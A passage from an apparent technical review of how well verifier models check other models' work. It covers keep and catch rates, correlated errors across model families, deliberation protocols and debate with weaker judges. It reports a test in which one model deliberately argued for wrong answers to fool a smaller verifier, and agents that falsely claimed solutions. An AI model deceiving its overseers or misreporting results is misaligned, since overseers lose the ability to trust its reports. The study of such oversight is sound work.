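All of these models are now old. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Their keep rates still fell on harder questions, and their catch rates still fell when the generator was stronger. Several studies from 2026 use much more capable verifiers, but they compare verifiers on the same findings and don't repeat the comparison between generators.

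*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models prove theorems and how well they check proofs. The proving test had 200 undergraduate problems and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams. For the checking test, experts with PhD-level training graded 888 model-written proofs. The researchers had removed proofs that were too easy to judge, so the rates below are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. The multipliers are calculated from the two rates.

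| Model | Score for proving undergraduate problems | Keep rate | Catch rate | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.6 |

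Better provers generally caught more faulty proofs. Across the 11 configurations that Kong and colleagues tested, the correlation between proving score and catch rate is about 0.6, and it rises to 0.9 without Claude Opus 4.8. Opus was the second-best prover, but its verdicts were no more informative than those of gpt-oss-120b, which scored about a third as high on proving. An operator who chose a skeptic by its mathematical reputation could easily have picked Opus. Opus may have accepted proofs too readily. If so, a prompt telling it to refute the proof might raise its catch rate but lower its keep rate somewhat.

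Extra effort also improved proving much more than checking. When GPT-5.5 went from high to extra-high effort, its proving score rose from 53.3 to 64.5, but its keep and catch rates each changed by only half a point.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models graded competition math proofs that human experts had already marked. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the large models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models' verdicts also varied more often when they judged the same proof three times.

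The prompt could matter more than the model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. It made the models reject many correct proofs, possibly because they objected to steps that were justified elsewhere in the proof.

Naik and colleagues also examined how models came to accept flawed proofs. In one case, gpt-oss-120b repeated an invalid step in its own reasoning and declared it sound. In another, it identified a missing argument, supplied one itself and passed the proof. Both kinds of mistake were common across models. The researchers then had Claude Code search for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. For 137 of them, at least one of 12 prompts exposed the right error. The small model could evidently find most of the errors, but it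 usually needed the right prompt. But the stricter prompts also made it reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so an operator can't count every objection as a refutation.

Outside mathematics, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested the same checking system with several underlying models. The system judged whether AI agents had met each of a set of requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top tier in that generation, it passed 21 requirements that the agents had not met. It passed 33 with the middle tier, Terra, and 63 with the smallest, Luna. It therefore caught about 97% of unmet requirements with Sol, 96% with Terra and 92% with Luna. It also wrongly marked 44 requirements as unmet with Sol, 63 with Terra and 68 with Luna.

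Anthropic's models didn't follow the same order. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly passed 48 unmet requirements, while the higher-tier Claude Opus 5 wrongly passed 60, so Sonnet looks like the better skeptic if only missed faults matter. But Sonnet also wrongly failed 96 requirements that the agents had met, more than twice as many as Opus, which wrongly failed 39.

Most of these verifiers were too lenient, but programs that models write to check solutions can be too strict. In all 36 configurations that *VerifierBench* tested, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections it analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Even a capable model can write a demanding test that includes an incorrect requirement.

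### Prover–verifier deliberation

In the studies above, the verifier usually gave its verdict without asking the generator anything. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, introduced a procedure in which a second model challenges the first. It is closer to a skeptic's work and works like this:

1. The generator, which they call the prover, chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. It supports the answer with a short statement, three to five claims that can be checked separately, and a paragraph of reasoning.
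2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it for a clear error, or questions the claim that seems weakest.
3. If the verifier asks a question, the prover defends the claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
4. In the standard setup, the exchange ends in rejection if the verifier hasn't reached a verdict after 12 turns.

The system keeps an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. If the prover switched answers under questioning, the system treats the result as uncertain, even if the verifier accepts the new answer. The two models keep separate histories, and the verifier receives the prover's written case but not its private reasoning.

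The main tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A follow-up, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, reports how often true and false initial answers survived, which gives the keep and catch rates:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Survivors that were correct | Other answers that were correct | Keep rate | Catch rate |
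|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 67% | 85% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54% | 96% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 57% | 5 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 25% | 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 73% | 63% |

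On GPQA, the smaller verifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic were useful. Surviving GPT-5.4 mini's check multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 12, and surviving Haiku's multiplied them by 4.5. The figure for GPT-5.4 mini depends on only two wrong answers that survived. Flash-Lite's result shows why high precision doesn't prove that a skeptic works. Of the answers it let through, 97.3% were correct, but so were 90.7% of those it didn't let through, because Gemini 3.1 Pro made only eight mistakes.

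On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that survived Haiku's checks were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The 95% confidence interval runs from −13.9 to +0.1, so Haiku's verdicts may have been merely uninformative. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers, the survivors were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest. This doesn't show that replacing Haiku with Gemini would fix the problem, since the prover changed as well.

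Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku questioned claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Judging by the rates in the follow-up, the loss of correct answers was at least as serious a problem. For the same two models, the catch rate fell from 85% on GPQA to 68% on the harder questions, while the keep rate fell from 67% to 25%. Haiku's catch rate on the harder questions was slightly higher than Gemini's, and the Claude pair did badly there mainly because so few correct answers survived. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found about difficult questions, though some correct answers may have been lost because Sonnet abandoned them when questioned, not because Haiku rejected them.

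In one comparison, replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier of Gemini 3.1 Pro's GPQA answers raised the share that survived from 57% to 75%, while precision stayed at 97.3%. The stronger verifier seems to have kept more correct answers without letting through a higher proportion of errors. However, this setup also allowed up to six attempts per question, which gave answers more chances to survive.

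Agreement among repeated answers can also identify reliable ones, without a verifier. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and trusted only unanimous answers. This selected 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the selected answers were correct. In the same paper, the standard procedure with Haiku selected 77%, with 84.2% correct. (The follow-up gives different figures for this pair, with 55% selected and 93.5% correct.) A stricter version, in which Haiku had to ask at least one question before accepting, selected 65%, with 89.9% correct. Unanimity was therefore more precise than the standard procedure at similar coverage, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

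The two methods caught different errors. Sonnet was unanimous but wrong on 12 questions, and the stricter version with Haiku rejected eight of those answers. On the 54% of questions where Sonnet was unanimous and its answer also survived Haiku, 96.3% of answers were correct. Asking the generator again shows whether its answer is stable, but questioning its argument can also expose a mistake that it repeats each time.

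### Honest mistakes and planted ones

The follow-up also tested whether Haiku could catch deliberate deception. Sonnet was given the correct answer to each GPQA question but had to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

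Haiku accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, a higher rate than in either deception test. With so few mistakes, the difference could be chance, but question difficulty is also a plausible explanation. Sonnet's honest mistakes were concentrated on questions it found hard, and Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer, probably found many of those hard too. In the deception tests, Sonnet defended a wrong answer to every question, including questions that both models found easy.

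*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for checking citations, found a similar pattern. Three language models detected between 66% and 73% of the false references that GPT-5.1 had generated, but at least 92% of the false references designed to fool a checker.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that an operator should measure a verifier's catch rate on the generator's own errors, because planted errors or errors from another model can make the rate look too high. If the generator changes, the operator should measure again, because the old rate no longer applies even if the verifier and its prompt stay the same.

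### Errors in the argument and errors of fact

Sedoc and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake a prover can make. Some are visible in the argument, such as a wrong sign or a step that doesn't follow. A verifier can find these by checking whether each step follows from the one before, even if it couldn't have produced the answer. Others come from a false belief, and the verifier needs to know the subject to notice them.

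The shop example from earlier sections contains both. A skeptic that has never seen the file can still tell that "the file has 10,412 lines, so it holds 10,412 orders" depends on every line being an order. But if the generator says that the clean-up job runs only on Sundays, the skeptic has to know the schedule or look it up to tell whether that is true.

Sedoc and colleagues support the distinction mainly with GPT-5.4 mini's result on GPQA chemistry, where every surviving answer was correct. They argue that chemistry questions often require long derivations in which a small model can spot a broken step. However, only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers (16%) survived, so the true precision could be as low as about 80%. The mini model rejected all of the roughly 36 wrong answers, but it also rejected about three quarters of the correct ones. This is useful if the operator can send the other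 questions elsewhere, but it could be the result of strictness as much as of skill at following derivations.

They also point to physics, where the answers that survived were only 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those rejected, and suggest that the mini model lacked the knowledge to question subtler claims. The percentages imply that GPT-5.4 gave only about four wrong physics answers and that the mini model rejected three of them. The gap was small because most of the rejected answers were correct, so it is weak evidence of which errors a small model can detect.

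Results by subject on Humanity's Last Exam are more suggestive. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between surviving answers and other answers was 49.1 points in mathematics, where much of the evidence is in the argument, and 17.1 points in biology and medicine, where more depends on facts. The gap in engineering was −24.3 points, but there were only 25 questions.

Davidson and colleagues provide a cleaner test of errors of fact, because their verifiers received a bare claim with no argument to examine. Besides the two models mentioned in the first section, they tested larger and smaller versions on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The false claims were plausible, with basketball scores off by one to ten points, for example. Here are the average results at low reasoning effort:

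| Model | Facts it could supply | Keep rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Smaller models had lower catch rates in both families. GPT-5.4 mini, which had stopped nearly every wrong answer on GPQA, was close to guessing here. Flash-Lite kept nearly as many true claims as Gemini 3.1 Pro but caught far fewer false ones, so a test using only true claims would barely show the difference.

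More reasoning didn't make up for missing knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, the models could supply no more facts than before. GPT-5.4 mini kept 91% of true claims, up from 71%, but caught 43% of false ones, down from 54%. The extra reasoning had mostly made it more willing to agree. Flash-Lite rejected more true claims as well as more false ones, and the two larger Gemini models barely changed.

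This supports the idea that a small skeptic is at a greater disadvantage when an error can't be seen in the argument. But partial knowledge can be enough to check a fact the skeptic couldn't supply. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 could give the score only half the time, yet it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

Davidson and colleagues found that models were worse at rejecting claims that were nearly right. They asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the American pop chart in a particular week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

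The models also didn't indicate when they couldn't judge a claim reliably. None of them ever refused to judge a lottery number, although GPT-5.4 nano often refused to supply one. This is probably partly because the models were instructed to answer "True" or "False", but an operator who allows "uncertain" still has to test whether the skeptic uses it on the claims it would otherwise get wrong.

The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a skeptic may miss an error that is plainly visible. The small models in Naik and colleagues' study had the whole proof but still repeated invalid steps or filled in missing ones. Different prompts helped them find those errors. However, a prompt cannot make up for a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether small models that could look facts up would match the large ones.

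## Using a skeptic from a different model family

A larger model from the generator's family may have learned the same false claim as the generator, because both trained on much the same material. Many operators therefore use a skeptic from another developer, as Agarwal did for the last stage of Refute-or-Promote. This usually reduces shared errors, but often not by much, and the skeptic's accuracy can matter more than who made it.

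### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Model judges often prefer answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that those answers are sometimes better, so the preference isn't necessarily bias. A cleaner test uses only wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them.

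All six models were more likely to accept their own errors. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Giving the verifier a fresh context and hiding which model wrote the answer evidently don't solve this problem.

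One reason a model can miss its own mistake is that it makes the same mistake again when checking. When Jin and colleagues asked for a new answer without showing the original wrong one, the new answer matched the original 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. A repeated mistake therefore looks like confirmation. Related models can also repeat each other's mistakes if they learned the same falsehood or favour the same shortcut.

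Another reason may be that the generator has already checked its work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The errors that remain in a modern model's answer are the ones its own checking missed, and a second check by the same model will probably miss many of them too.

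### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues mainly studied how a verifier's usefulness depends on its relation to the generator. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families. They counted a developer's base models and the further-trained versions of those models as separate families, so some "cross-family" pairs are closely related.

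*Verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. The first section's skeptic raised the share of true findings from 20% to 60%, a gain of 40 percentage points. An operator could expect this much improvement from asking the generator for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and the pairs with higher calculated gains improved more.

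Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and generally largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In both Qwen families, training the models to reason reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking other families' answers.

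Part of this pattern would appear even if family made no difference. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is strong too, while its cross-family results average over many weaker generators. A skeptic that gains 40 points on a generator with 20% accuracy could gain only about 8 on one with 90% accuracy, even if its verdicts were equally informative. Zhou and colleagues showed that strong generators' mistakes are also harder to catch. Jin and colleagues adjusted for that difficulty and still found a large effect, but they compared a model with itself, not with others in its family.

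Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing vector representations of the text. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Among cross-family pairs, gains were also smaller when the solutions were more similar. This suggests choosing a skeptic whose solutions differ from the generator's, whichever company made it. However, ability may again explain some of the pattern, since two strong models probably write more similar solutions than a strong and a weak one.

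Gains also depended on the type of task, and were highest for Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle), and two sets of mathematics problems. A completed Sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve. The product of two matrices isn't much easier to check than to compute, and a question about chemistry or social science requires roughly the same knowledge to check as to answer. For findings that depend on such knowledge, a skeptic from another family is useful mainly if it has relevant knowledge that the generator lacks.

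### How independent another developer's model is

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on shared mistakes. It uses answers published by Stanford's HELM project, from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, covering 349 models on Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

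Kim and colleagues then estimated which factors were associated with higher agreement between models. In the HELM data, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. Choosing models from different developers is therefore an unreliable way to avoid shared errors, and the capable models that an operator would most like to pair may share many of them. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

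More recent models also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the three models' verdicts made the same mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Each developer's higher-tier model made these mistakes too. Some of these mistakes may not be real errors, because most items asked for a rating on a scale, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the models never saw.

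Models differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 judged coding agents' work strictly and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was strict. A skeptic from another family may therefore catch more errors only because it is stricter, not because its errors are independent of those made by the model that produced the findings.

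### A stronger relative or a different family

An operator often has to choose between a stronger model from the generator's family and an equal or weaker one from elsewhere. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers both. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

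share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. For their main comparison of families, they trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity instead of using its written answers. The average correlation between paired models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

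The table applies the formula to four possible skeptics, using the measured correlations and invented error rates. The generator accepts 20% of false claims, and the last column assumes these are the false findings it would report.

| Skeptic | False claims it accepts | Correlation | Both accept | Catch rate on the generator's false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
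| Equal, other family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Stronger, same family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Weaker, other family | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |

On these assumptions, halving the skeptic's error rate helps more than changing its model family, and a weaker skeptic from a different family is the worst choice. A stronger skeptic from the generator's own family would stop outperforming one from a different family that is only as capable as the generator if the correlation between the stronger skeptic's errors and the generator's exceeded about 0.51. That is possible, since errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work than when both judge fixed claims, as they did here.

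Few experiments vary model family and size separately. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues ran one on 300 claims with supplied evidence in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Two proposers, both Qwen3.5-27B, quoted passages for or against each claim. An auditor then read the quotations without knowing which side each had been quoted to support, and the system gave a verdict only if the auditor's readings supported one.

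| Auditor | Verdicts given | Verdicts that were correct | Errors shared with Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model) | 153 | 79% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (smaller relative) | 156 | 81% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B (other family) | 168 | 77% | 0.54 |

The last column shows how much the system's errors overlap with those Qwen3.5-27B made when it judged the claims alone. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means errors on exactly the same claims. The differences are small enough to be chance, and there is no sign in them that the skeptic from the other model family was more independent. When the models judged the claims alone, the overlap was 0.78 between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma and 0.52 between the two Qwen models.

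The two larger models resembled each other partly because both often answered that there was not enough information. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt on the 9B model and switched reasoning off, so the larger models might do better under other conditions. They also had a larger Qwen model audit the 9B model's proposals, which left accuracy almost unchanged, but they didn't test Gemma on those proposals. The study therefore doesn't show whether a stronger model from the same family is a better auditor than a model from a different family.

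*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, though with small models and no written refutations. It measures how improbable an answer's words are according to a second model, the checker. The checker's score is how often a wrong answer is rated more improbable than a right one, where guessing gives 50%. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to trivia questions, the score was 94% with a larger Llama as the checker and 74% with a similarly large Qwen. The larger Llama also answered more of the questions correctly (67% against 59%), which may explain some of its lead. On multiple-choice questions the scores were 82% and 79%, and on school mathematics the two were level. Across all model pairs, a checker's advantage in ability over the answering model made no clear difference on multiple-choice questions but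 helped with recalling facts.

The best evidence for using a skeptic from a different family comes from *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). They added misleading cues to questions, such as a statement that leading experts recommend a wrong answer, and had a second model review the first one's reasoning. With that cue, accuracy was 83% when GPT-4o reviewed Qwen2.5-72B, and 74% when Qwen2.5-72B reviewed its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o also did better with two of the three other cues. But the two reviewers checked different models' work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family.

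The most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, was not the best reviewer either. On its own, it got 87.5% of questions right when told that most people had chosen a wrong answer. When it reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning on such questions, accuracy was only 40%. This is another reason to withhold the generator's reasoning from the skeptic at first, and to test the skeptic on the kind of work it will check.

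None of these experiments compared a stronger model from the same family with an equal or weaker model from a different family when both were told to refute the same findings from a leading 2026 model. Until one does, the arithmetic favours choosing the more accurate skeptic and using model family to decide only between models that are about equally accurate.

### Using both

An operator who can run two reviews can use one from the same model and one from a different family. Song also compared pairs of reviews on Claude's 30 texts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more (52 to 62% of the errors found) than a Claude review and one by another developer's model (37 to 46%).

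This advantage may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its belonging to a different model family. On the 29 texts where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could be due to chance. The families did seem to have different strengths, with Claude scoring higher on code and GPT-5.4 on technical tutorials. A single review by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than a fresh Claude review.

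*Viva La Vida* (2026) reports a similar case in mathematics. Agents searching for a proof claimed twelve times to have solved an open problem. In three of those cases, a Gemini verifier approved the solution, once calling it "mathematically rigorous", and a GPT verifier rejected it. The paper credits the disagreement between models with blocking the false claims, and an operator relying on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. But the GPT verifier approved none of the solutions, so it would have blocked all three false claims alone.

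A skeptic from a different model family can also raise false alarms. By Song's count, 187 of the 1,995 false alarms in cross-model reviews came from the reviewer's own assumptions, and most of these were claims that some tool or feature connected with the generator did not exist. This count comes from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand. Still, a skeptic with different training data could plausibly mistake something unfamiliar for something that doesn't exist, so the judge should require a search before upholding such an objection.

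Adding a weaker model can lower quality if the system blends its output into the result. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model combine six draft answers into one. The combined answers won 59.1% of comparisons with a reference model's answers when the drafts came from six different models, and 65.7% when all six drafts came from the best of those models. Variety helped when quality was equal, but mixing models usually meant including worse drafts. In a second experiment, with three specialized models, repeated drafts from the best model for each task beat all 13 mixtures tested. Even on a combined task designed to favour mixing, only two mixtures beat repeated drafts from a single model, and by less than half a percentage point.

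These systems merged answers and didn't check findings, so the result applies only loosely to skeptics. A weak skeptic that finds one real counterexample is useful no matter how many errors it misses, if someone tests the counterexample. But a weak skeptic can make the decision worse if its opinion counts as a vote or if a judge model reads that opinion alongside better objections.

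## Checking findings when no stronger model is available

When findings come from the most capable model available, the skeptic has to be another copy of that model, a rival of similar ability or a weaker model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, such verifiers caught few of a strong generator's mistakes. Operators who can't afford the top model, or who have to keep confidential data on local machines, may face the same problem. The skeptic then needs an advantage other than greater capability, such as an easier question, a tool, more attempts or special training.

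### Smaller claims

A weak skeptic may be able to check part of a claim even when it can't judge the whole. Zhang and colleagues, whose deception tests appeared earlier, also worked out what a limited verifier can guarantee by doing this. They assumed a human verifier, but the reasoning applies equally to a weak model.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet *J* requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the claim is false, at least one requirement fails, so a check of one requirement chosen at random exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. The model can't lower this probability by arguing, because it doesn't choose the requirement and the check is made against fixed records. A false claim passes *t* such checks with probability at most (1 − 1/*J*)^*t*.

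With ten requirements, the skeptic needs 29 random checks to bring that probability below 5%, but it could check all ten instead. Random checks save work only when each one is likely to expose a false claim. The standard example is Freivalds' test for the product of two matrices. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies it by the claimed product, and compares the results. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes all five of a series of five tests at most about 3% of the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, five tests take about 15 million simple operations, while ordinary multiplication takes about a billion.

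Most findings have no such shortcut. To find one wrong step in a 200-step proof, the skeptic has to examine every step, and its mistakes add up. A skeptic that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will find fault with about 98% of correct 200-step proofs. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

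Splitting a finding into parts can also hide faults in how the parts fit together, such as a word that changes meaning from one step to the next or a case that no part covers. The operator should therefore add the claim that the parts together imply the whole finding, and have the skeptic check that too.

### Tools and formal proof

When a tool can answer a question, the difference in ability between the two models may hardly matter. In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, a test refuted a reported flaw that even a higher-tier arbiter had confirmed. A weak skeptic may still choose the wrong test or misread the result, but the operator can have the generator do some of this work. A model strong enough to find an obscure bug can usually supply an input that triggers it, and one that can prove a theorem may be able to write the proof in Lean. The skeptic then only has to run the input or compare the formal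 statement with the intended one.

That comparison still requires understanding, as MAESTRO's push–relabel example showed, and many findings can't be stated formally. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising. They propose having models turn such claims into forecasts and scoring them against what later happens. The scores come too late to check an individual finding, but a record of them would show an operator which kinds of findings have deserved trust.

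### More computation

A skeptic can also try to refute the same finding many times. The best-known example is a DeepSeek model, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. For the hardest competition problems, the same model wrote the proofs and checked them. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then used the objections to write better proofs, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

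Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model had usually found real faults in its own proofs. Passing all the checks was therefore a good sign of correctness, even though no stronger model did the checking. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total, and the developers had trained the model specifically to check proofs.

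Repeated checks can catch flaws that a single check would usually miss. If one check notices a subtle flaw 5% of the time, and the checks err independently, 64 of them will find it 96% of the time. But false objections also accumulate, so the more checks an operator runs, the more those objections need review. If each check raises a false objection to 1% of correct proofs, and one objection is enough to reject a proof, 64 checks will reject 47% of correct proofs. If a judge then reviews the objections, upholding 95% of sound ones and 10% of unsound ones, about 94% of correct proofs will survive, along with 4% of flawed ones.

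In practice, checks by one model aren't independent, so a flaw the model can't detect at all will survive any number of them. Longer thinking doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5's keep and catch rates barely changed when Kong and colleagues raised its effort. Varying the prompt is more promising. It helped a small model find nearly all the errors in Naik and colleagues' study.

### Opposing advocates before a weaker judge

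Debate is another way to use a second copy of the strongest model. The copy argues against the original's findings, and a judge may recognize the flaws it points out even if the judge could never have found them alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. When a single advocate argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, the figures were 54% and 78%. More persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single advocate.

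The judges in this experiment were limited by missing information rather than by ability. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so giving the judge the text worked better than any debate about it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged its own debates. Apparently, a debate can fail to help because the judge is too weak to follow it, or because the judge is strong enough that the debate only distracts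 it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it believed. Without an opponent, it convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent acting as the skeptic, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a format closer to a skeptic's work. One copy of a model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for or against it, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and every participant could see the whole problem. The last column compares the judge's accuracy in this format with its accuracy when the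 first copy argued unopposed. Accuracy is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Generator and skeptic | Judge | Problems | Share each model solves alone | Gain from adding the skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
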